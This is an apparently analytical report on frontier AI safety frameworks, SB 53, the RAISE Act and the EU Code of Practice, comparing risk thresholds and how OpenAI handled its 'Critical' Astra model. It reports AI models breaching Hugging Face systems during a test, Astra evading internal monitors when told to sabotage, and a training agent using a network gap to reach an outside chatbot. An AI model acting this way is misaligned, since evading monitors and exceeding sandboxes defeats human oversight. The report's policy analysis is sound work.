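| Illinois | Public from 2028, with redactions; auditors can see the full text | Public, machine-readable summary | Confidential summary to the state's emergency management agency |
| EU Code | Full text to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary | Relevant results and samples to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary | No separate report; Model Reports describe internal use |

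### How much secrecy is justified

Some of this information is dangerous to publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that details of a company's safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, to evade them. Publishing commercial details can also cause harm. For example, if a company revealed that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might speed up their own. The paper also raises the possibility that companies will examine their practices less closely if they have to publish what they find. This may be the best argument for a confidential channel, because regulators can't learn from a company about problems it never looks for.

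The business groups that opposed SB 53 considered even the confidential summaries risky, because criminals and foreign adversaries might try to get hold of them. They also called quarterly filing unnecessary. In support, they quoted advice from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that developers should be careful about disclosing specific vulnerabilities. But that passage begins by stating that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security. It supports separating dangerous details from harmless ones, which is a poor basis for opposing a confidential summary.

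On that approach, a company should publish its threshold and the score it compared with it, but keep the test materials secret. Company A would gain no security by hiding the figure of 3 in 40 after announcing that the model was below the threshold. Without the figure, outsiders have to take the company's word that the result wasn't close.

When results are confidential, scrutiny of them also depends on the regulator's staff. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of *The California Report*, told CalMatters that SB 53's effect would depend heavily on how the state implements and enforces it. The legislature's floor analysis estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year to read internal-use summaries, review incident reports and carry out its other duties under the law. That could pay for staff to read the documents carefully, but probably not for a team able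 to repeat a developer's tests.

Companies seem unlikely to fill the gap voluntarily. Bommasani's group at Stanford found in 2025 that the average transparency score of the companies it tracks had fallen over the previous year.

### Proposals for reporting on internal use

Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what companies should disclose about the models they use internally. Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. They list questions about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and give priority to four:

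- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones in relevant fields?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process for its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

Companies would publish general answers and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Large developers already have to prepare quarterly summaries for California, so Charnock and colleagues suggest using redacted copies of these as the public version. That would restore some of the openness that the legislature removed in September 2025.

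The question about capabilities matters most for thresholds. If Company A's internal model enabled 20 of the 40 volunteers to succeed, a transparency report on the public model could be accurate and still give readers a badly outdated picture of what the company had built. A general answer would correct that picture without revealing how the test worked. Companies have already published similar information. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it spent 24 hours testing Claude Mythos Preview for signs of misalignment before deploying it widely among its staff.

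Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify such reports, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead because regulators and others could later use the written record against them. This is too optimistic about confidential filings, because only a few officials can compare them with what later happens.

Even an honest company can report only the problems it knows about. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has since assessed the risks of internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave it access to its most capable internal models. None of the three state laws requires developers to give outside evaluators that kind of access.

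## What developers have published

By September 2026 the largest American AI developers had published safety frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had written separate documents for the new laws. Most of the thresholds describe in words what a dangerous model could do, and few contain a number. Several developers have removed numbers they once used. There is little sign that the laws have made the thresholds more precise.

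### The documents in force

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the frameworks, including earlier versions, of the twelve developers that had published one. The table gives the latest document from each of the eight large American companies in that collection.

| Developer | Latest document | Date | Connection to the laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, version 2 | 24 July 2026 | Written for SB 53 and other rules |
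| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Written for SB 53 and the EU Code |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | Uses the laws' terms |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Continues a voluntary policy |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | 7 April 2026 | Continues a voluntary policy |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | Continues a voluntary policy; changelog cites "regulatory obligations" |
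| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Predates SB 53 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 | Predates SB 53 |

Anthropic published the first version of its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its plans. Anthropic said the document would be its framework under SB 53, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The company can therefore promise more in the voluntary policy without adding those promises to the framework that California requires it to follow.

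OpenAI similarly publishes one framework and keeps a longer one for the EU Code. The public *Frontier Governance Framework* covers California's requirement and summarizes the longer document. The AI Office may therefore have more detailed thresholds than the public does. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its voluntary Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks.

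OpenAI published its new document almost five months after SB 53 took effect. That doesn't prove the document was late, because the law doesn't require a separate document and the Preparedness Framework already contained thresholds. In February, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law, the company told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it complied.

Amazon and Nvidia are harder to judge. Both easily pass the revenue test, but there is no public list of covered companies, so an outsider can't tell whether a company with an old document is neglecting a duty to update it or has no such duty.

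Mistral AI, a French developer, has no framework in Zhu's collection, although it promised one under the Seoul commitments. This breaks that promise but does not necessarily breach the EU Code, which Mistral signed later. If it has a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a framework, but it may not have to publish even a summary.

### Cyberattack thresholds side by side

Cyberattacks are a good test of how comparable the thresholds are, because several companies describe much the same danger. The Google quotation comes from Anterola and colleagues, and the Meta quotation comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Both companies have since issued new versions, so the table gives the date of each text.

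| Developer and text | Threshold | Kind | What decides it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Tier 2, May 2026 | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Capability; no number | Test scores set in advance, then "holistic judgment" | None specified for this tier |
| OpenAI Tier 3, May 2026 | "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Capability; no number | Same as Tier 2 | None specified for this tier |
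| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Expected harm; no number | Comparison with a world without generative AI | Tighter security for the weights; possible limits on misuse |
| Meta, February 2025 | "Automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" | Capability; no number | How far the model makes the attack possible | No release at the "high" level; halt development at "critical" |

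Alternatively, a model reaches OpenAI's Tier 2 if it can automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws, and Tier 3 if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but the public document doesn't name the tests or the scores. OpenAI also weighs the scores with other evidence, such as attacks by human experts and the quality of the tests, before deciding whether a model has reached a tier. This is sensible, because a single benchmark can mislead, but it means that an outsider with the full results still couldn't show that OpenAI had applied the threshold wrongly.

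OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. The company presents this more cautious approach as an example of what it has done and doesn't promise to take it every time.

Suppose a new model can break into a well-defended company network without help, and its developer offers it only to vetted customers. The model would reach OpenAI's Tier 2 regardless of who had access to it. It might not reach Google's threshold, which as worded depends on how much harm those customers were likely to cause. Under Meta's wording, the model would match one of the listed attacks, and Meta would then ask whether attackers could carry out that attack without the model.

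Despite these differences, Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's middle level and Google's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so the two companies could agree on a common minimum. They found no equivalent at Google or Anthropic for OpenAI's top level.

Anthropic covers cyber offence in its compliance framework but not in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 the voluntary policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but stated that the threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Anthropic dropped the category from that policy in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues concluded that Anthropic had no cyber threshold, which is true only of the voluntary policy. The compliance framework has a system of tiers for evaluating models. According to its changelog, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic revised the tiers for all four of its risk categories in March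 2026.

The safeguards are often vaguer than the thresholds. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable, but its legal document doesn't specify what Tier 2 requires beyond Tier 1. In April 2026, Meta changed its response at the "high" level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Readers who know that a model has reached one of these levels still can't predict which protections the company will add.

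OpenAI's biological threshold is better designed in one respect, because it uses a fixed baseline. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI therefore can't make a model look harmless by comparing it with a rival's model or with its own previous release. The cyber tiers have no fixed baseline.

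### Thresholds with numbers

A few companies have put numbers in their frameworks, and the numbers measure quite different things:

- **Dishonesty at xAI.** In December 2025 xAI's criterion for deployment included a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would have passed.
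- **The speed of research at OpenAI.** The Preparedness Framework has a threshold for AI that improves AI. A model reaches it if it produces a generation's worth of progress in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and keeps this up for several months. If a generation took ten months in 2024, the threshold would be two months.
- **The speed of research at Google DeepMind.** Until September 2025, one threshold was AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates".
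- **Deaths and damage at xAI.** Its 2025 framework set a limit of "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from misuse of its models in certain kinds of attack. It did not give the probability of such an event that xAI would accept.

Numerical thresholds are easier to check but aren't necessarily strict. The MASK criterion was precise but very lenient. OpenAI's research threshold is more useful, although someone still has to decide what counts as a generation of progress.

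Two of these numbers have been removed. In June 2026 xAI replaced the MASK criterion with a statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk, "incorporating a margin of security". The wording resembles that of the EU Code, which xAI has signed, but the Code calls for measurable tiers for loss of control, and the new statement includes no measurable criterion. xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version.

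Google DeepMind removed the factor of two and the years from its research threshold, which now refers to progress accelerating from "historical rates". It also changed "Can or has been used" to "Has been used", so evidence that a model could accelerate research is no longer enough, and somebody must have used it to do so. Google's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened", which seems inconsistent with the changes to this one.

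Zhu found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from their threshold commitments in this way. Anthropic's voluntary policy used to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also accounts for more efficient methods. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this trigger and adopted risk reports every three to six months. The trigger determined when to test a model, not how dangerous the model could be, so losing it matters less, and a fixed schedule has advantages. Companies can have good reasons to drop a number that was badly chosen or is out of date, but xAI and Google DeepMind could have chosen better numbers instead of replacing theirs with words.

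### How researchers have scored the frameworks

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the research organisation SaferAI published in December 2025. It covers twelve companies and uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

- identifying risks;
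- analysing them and setting limits;
- reducing them;
- governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them.

For each criterion, a researcher gave the company one of seven scores, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest standard), and two other researchers reviewed the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The study counted only what was in the frameworks, so a company got no credit for a good test described only in a separate report on a model.

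Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon and Microsoft 18% each, and xAI and Nvidia 16% each. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company adopting the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could have raised their scores substantially by adopting one another's practices.

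The results on risk limits were particularly poor. Meta scored highest for setting a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Meta earned credit for describing the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each field, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. None of the twelve expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none explained how it had sought outside advice or public views on the right level.

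Companies did better at describing capability thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50% because they had several levels that triggered different responses. Only four of the twelve companies scored above 10% for quantitative thresholds. None set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as promising that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round its filters would succeed.

Without such a standard, a reader can't tell whether the safeguards are strong enough for the threshold that triggers them. SaferAI checked whether each company had argued that its pairings of threshold and safeguard would keep the risk within its stated limit, and no company scored above 50%. The *Second Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which risk thresholds are often implicit in a company's decision to restrict or delay a model and don't rest on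 measurable evidence of harm.

SaferAI checked whether each commitment was present, not whether it was any good, so these percentages don't measure safety. A company can score well with clear thresholds that are set far too high. SaferAI also couldn't see whether companies kept their promises. Other reviewers have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's ranking with 24%.

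The scores are now out of date as well. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's voluntary policy of May 2025, not its compliance framework, which appeared the same month as the study. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since published new documents or versions. The study is still the best guide to what companies had written before SB 53 took effect, and its criteria would work well for assessing the later documents.

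### What changed when disclosure became compulsory

OpenAI offers the clearest comparison because it has kept its voluntary framework alongside the legally required one. Its *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, before California passed SB 53.

| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage |
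| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and wider loss of control |
| Numerical capability threshold | Yes, for self-improvement | None |
| Safeguards for each level | Lists possible safeguards at "High"; halts development at "Critical" | None specified by tier |
| Models covered | Doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds | Models that the laws cover |

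OpenAI's new definition of severe harm results directly from the law, since it uses California's figures. However, it mentions only deaths, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. The omission probably has little effect, because OpenAI states elsewhere in the document that it means catastrophic risk as California defines it.

OpenAI lowered the financial figure at least a hundredfold but barely changed its cyber thresholds. Tier 3 is almost word for word the old "Critical" level. Tier 2 repeats the old "High" level and adds that the model must provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which if anything makes the tier harder to reach. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from the amount of harm it wanted to prevent, such a large change should have lowered them. It more likely kept the existing thresholds and put the statutory definition in front of them.

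OpenAI's legal document is also less specific than its voluntary policy where precision would create legal risk. It omits the research-speed threshold and doesn't tie safeguards to particular tiers. SB 53 makes published frameworks binding, which gives developers an incentive to be vague. The omissions fit that incentive, but OpenAI's motive is unknown, and the missing details may be in the longer version for the AI Office. Californians can't read that version, and the public text gives them less to hold OpenAI to than the voluntary policy does.

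The new document adds some useful commitments. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year and to publish any material update, with its reasons, within 30 days. It also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning would fail. These commitments closely follow the duties in SB 53 and the Code.

The EU seems to have had a separate influence on which risks companies cover. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks but isn't on California's list. Anthropic's announcement in December 2025 didn't mention it, but in March 2026 the company added "nascent risk tiers" for manipulation, according to its changelog. OpenAI now covers manipulation too, but describes its approach as exploratory and publishes no tiers. On the public evidence, OpenAI hasn't yet met the Code's requirements for this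 risk.

A legal minimum can also weaken a voluntary commitment. Microsoft used to commit to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve, writing in its changelog that it was aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations". The Code allows at most twelve months between assessments.

Zhu provides the only broad comparison of revisions before and after SB 53 took effect, tracking individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The share was 78% for versions dated before 1 January 2026 and 72% for later ones.

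That small improvement could easily be due to chance. The headline figure of 75% leaves out 173 commitments that companies added, so it may make the frameworks look worse than they are. If every addition counts as an improvement, weakening makes up just under half of all the changes. Companies were no more open about their revisions after the law took effect. They failed to clearly identify 67% of material changes in their own accounts, compared with 60% before, though this comparison rests on only five later revisions and three earlier ones. Language models helped with the coding and carried out the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from the comparison, and the data wouldn't support one.

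It is also difficult to credit the laws with thresholds that companies had already published in voluntary frameworks, because legislators drew on those frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Anthropic described much of its compliance framework as an evolution of what it had done for years.

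Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning such commitments. Its own experience shows that the law's effect depends heavily on which document contains the commitment. In February 2026, with the law in force, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally from its voluntary policy. It did so openly and explained its reasons, but the law didn't prevent the change. Its compliance framework continued to cover cyberattacks after the voluntary policy had dropped them. This is probably the best example of the law keeping a threshold published, though Anthropic might have kept cyberattacks in the voluntary policy if it hadn't had a second document that covered them.

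The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published a month after SB 53 took effect, described the effectiveness of safety frameworks as still uncertain. The frameworks were too recent to provide much evidence of whether companies complied with them, and quantitative thresholds were rare. The newer documents show that legal duties can change what companies write about, but not whether a company would have made a different decision about a dangerous model without the law.

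## What must happen when a threshold is crossed or rewritten

No American state law requires a developer to stop when a model crosses a risk threshold. The developer must keep the commitments in its own framework, but it can change them. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they decide what is acceptable. Under these rules, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that a model had reached its highest level of cyber capability and released it two days later.

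### The sequence in the state laws

California's statute requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company applies mitigations based on its threshold assessments. The framework must also describe how the company reviews those assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The company must then comply with its framework. The statute doesn't specify any mitigation, or what the company must do if its review finds the mitigations inadequate.

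Company A, the invented firm from the earlier examples, has a biological threshold of 4 successes among 40 volunteers. Suppose 6 succeed with its new model. If the company promised in its framework to withhold such a model until outside experts have failed to get past its filters, California can enforce that promise. But if it promised only "proportionate" safeguards, it can add a filter, record its review and release the model the same day.

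The legislature knew it was relying heavily on companies' judgment. It wrote in its findings that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

The required review may also come late. The law ties it to decisions to deploy a model or use it extensively within the company, but doesn't define "extensively". A company could argue that a model still in training or testing has reached neither stage, yet OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The framework must separately cover catastrophic risk from internal use, but the company also chooses what to commit to there.

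### New York's repealed prohibition

The original RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have found a release unlawful even if the developer had followed its safety protocol perfectly, and a vague protocol would have given the developer no protection.

The March 2026 amendment removed this rule and put nothing similar in its place. As in California, any limit on a release will come from the developer's own framework.

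Governor Hochul's complaint that the original obligations lacked specificity is partly justified here. Courts apply reasonableness standards to many dangerous products, but they have no case law on AI models, so a developer would have had to guess what a judge might consider unreasonable. The prohibition also covered only deployment, so a company could have continued training a dangerous model. Even so, it was the only rule in the three states that would have let someone other than the developer decide that a model was too dangerous to release.

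### The European condition

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, signatories agree to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, or the developer can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, the developer must hold back the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it, as necessary, before going further. It must also add mitigations and then repeat the assessment from the beginning.

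Before the final pre-release tests, signatories must run lighter tests to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. They must run these at trigger points, such as a certain amount of training computation or an expansion to more users, which they choose and justify in their frameworks. Worrying results should lead to a deeper assessment.

If Company A signed the Code, it would therefore have to consider whether it was acceptable even to keep training the model after 6 volunteers succeeded. The company might decide that it was, because nobody outside the company could use the model and its weights were well protected. The AI Office would later receive an account of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators or governments had influenced the decision, but the Code doesn't require the AI Office to agree with it.

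### OpenAI's "Critical" model

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework is unusually firm about models with Critical cyber capability. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

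On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached this level, which roughly means that a model can attack many well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI tightened security and paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

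OpenAI had also slowed down because of the Hugging Face breach, which didn't involve Astra. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it secured its research systems. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many tasks and the company's largest planned training run were still on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and later gave a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same rating.

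It isn't clear that OpenAI ever had to halt development completely. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. Some work on Astra continued in August, but the company listed stricter controls in the same announcement that gave the warning. If that list was the standard, the required halt ended immediately. OpenAI probably complied with the framework's wording, but neither August announcement sets out a complete standard, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI finished writing one.

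In the same framework, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, the most serious level, though it did not promise to. On 18 August it was still planning that update, and *Path to Astra* applied the 2025 definition of Critical without mentioning a new version. OpenAI therefore had to improvise part of its response to that level.

OpenAI was cautious about the rating, acting on a suspicion that Astra was Critical 25 days before confirming it. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, agrees with the rating, although it reports that the outside testing firm Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

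Assessing whether the safeguards were good enough is much harder, because the framework sets no specific standard for them. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether they do, with advice from an internal safety group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

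The results for Astra illustrate the problem. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving prohibited cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters, monitoring and restricted access are supposed to stop the harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. OpenAI considered the combined safeguards sufficient, and someone who disagreed couldn't point to a requirement in the framework that Astra had failed to meet.

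The LessWrong review also expresses doubt that the pauses achieved much. OpenAI began training a stronger internal model on 28 August, and about a week later it had solved a famous mathematical problem. If capabilities can advance this quickly, a delay of a few weeks is useful mainly for installing controls that work on the next model.

Those controls only partly worked on 20 September. An AI agent in training exploited a gap in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Under its August procedure, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI then suspended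 training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, a broader stop than the one it made after suspecting that Astra was Critical.

### What the laws required for Astra

SB 53 had little effect on these decisions. If OpenAI used enough computation for Astra to count as a frontier model, the company had to follow its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework's Tier 3 matches Critical but does not tell OpenAI to halt development. It includes only a general promise not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable. The framework also covers internal models only "in some cases", and Astra was an internal model until September.

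If OpenAI had ignored its promise to halt, California's attorney general would have had difficulty enforcing it. The attorney general could have argued that OpenAI's voluntary framework is part of its legal one, since OpenAI writes that the two together describe its practices. That argument is weak because OpenAI has designated only one of them as its legal framework. A charge of misleading the public would have been more promising, since SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

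California may have been able to enforce the promise earlier in the year. If the Preparedness Framework served as OpenAI's legal framework until the new document appeared on 28 May, the promise to halt was legally binding for almost five months and stopped being binding ten weeks before OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended this. Its announcement said openly that the voluntary framework includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

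At release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) could serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires for a frontier model. The law didn't require the public warning of 7 August.

OpenAI has signed the EU Code, so Measure 4.2 was more relevant. Once the company couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, it could reasonably foresee that the risk might become unacceptable, so it had to act before proceeding. Pausing the less secure work and continuing the rest could satisfy the measure, provided OpenAI had judged the risk from the remaining work acceptable.

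The Code requires one tier that the current model has not reached, so OpenAI also needed a fourth cyber tier. Its public document stops at Tier 3, but the longer version for the AI Office may include a fourth.

| Rule applied to a model like Astra | Must development stop? | Must release wait? | Who decides whether the risk is low enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards | Until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | OpenAI |
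| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (binding under SB 53) | No explicit promise | While the remaining risk is unacceptable | OpenAI |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (never in force) | No | If release would create an unreasonable risk | Ultimately a court |
| RAISE Act as amended (from 2027) | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Only if the developer's framework promises it | The developer |
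| EU Code, Measure 4.2 (voluntary) | While the risk is unacceptable | While the risk is unacceptable | The developer, which must give the AI Office its reasons |

### Changing the framework

A developer can rewrite a promise it doesn't want to keep. California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. An honest justification is enough even if it is unconvincing, though a knowingly false one could break the rule against misleading statements.

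The 30 days also create a gap between changing a threshold and publishing the change. Suppose Company A gets its result of 6 successes on 1 March. It raises its threshold from 4 to 8 on 2 March, releases the model on 3 March, and publishes the new framework on 1 April, explaining that the old threshold was too cautious. SB 53 doesn't expressly prohibit this. The better reading is that the company must comply with the framework on its website until it replaces it, because otherwise the public could spend a month relying on a threshold the company had already abandoned. But the company could avoid this dispute by publishing the new threshold on 2 March, which would make the release lawful.

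The EU Code makes a change like this harder to defend. Under Measure 1.3, every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The AI Office also receives the unredacted update, in which Company A would have to justify how a threshold of 8 ensures that the risk is acceptable. The framework as a whole must remain at least state of the art. The AI Office doesn't approve changes in advance, but it has grounds to challenge them.

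Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate or they aren't following it. Reasons can include near misses, new model capabilities and safeguards that stop working. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify, although California's emergency office considered it too minor to report under SB 53. Each assessment must record any failures to follow the framework, the reasons for them and a plan to prevent more. SB 53 doesn't require a company to record such failures.

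### OpenAI's revision of 2025

A company can change its framework substantially while explaining the changes openly, as OpenAI did when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels because it had not been using them in practice. It also stopped tracking persuasion, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research, and began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate risk.

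Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards. The change was smaller than this suggests, because the 2023 version applied its limit to the risk that remained after safeguards. The decision on persuasion was more significant. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its new criteria for severe harm and that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and replied that the need for a wider response didn't excuse OpenAI from responding itself.

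SB 53 wasn't yet law when OpenAI made these changes, but it probably wouldn't have prevented any of them. OpenAI published the new text with a change log and its reasons, which is about all that California now requires. The EU Code would have prevented one of the changes, because harmful manipulation is among the compulsory risks that a company can't drop.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

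The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Fortune's summary, that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, leaves out most of these conditions.

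The reasoning behind the clause is sound but incomplete. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict filters on an equally capable one may mostly inconvenience honest users, including people who defend computer systems. But not every attacker will switch to the rival's model, and a second weakly protected model makes it harder for the authorities to solve the problem by shutting down the first.

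If many companies adopted the clause, the least careful developer would determine how far the others could weaken their safeguards. Suppose three developers have safeguards that block 95%, 90% and 50% of dangerous requests. The clause would require the first two to stay above the third, but they could still drop to just above 50% if they decided that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Under the framework, its safety group must consider the risk that other companies' models already create when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause would require OpenAI to acknowledge publicly that it was lowering its requirements, but that condition may not apply if the group concludes that a weaker safeguard is now sufficient. *Path to Astra* justifies the release by the strength of Astra's safeguards and doesn't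 cite any rival model.

OpenAI's legal framework has no competitor clause, but the EU Code has a similar provision for security. Under the Code, a signatory doesn't have to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it also means that one company can end other companies' security duties under the Code by publishing its model's weights.

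### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 gives companies an incentive to promise less as well as to write vaguely. A company that promises to halt development at a given capability must later either lose time to its competitors or risk a fine for breaking the promise.

Companies also face pressure from competition, which can weaken promises that no court would enforce. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, which was part of a voluntary policy that SB 53 didn't make binding.

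One good reason to let companies rewrite their thresholds is that some turn out to be wrong. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 日本時事新聞, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical. If the two were similarly capable, OpenAI's worst incident involved a model below the level at which its framework required full safeguards during development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. A law that froze thresholds, or made companies wait for approval to change them, could have delayed corrections that the breach showed were necessary.

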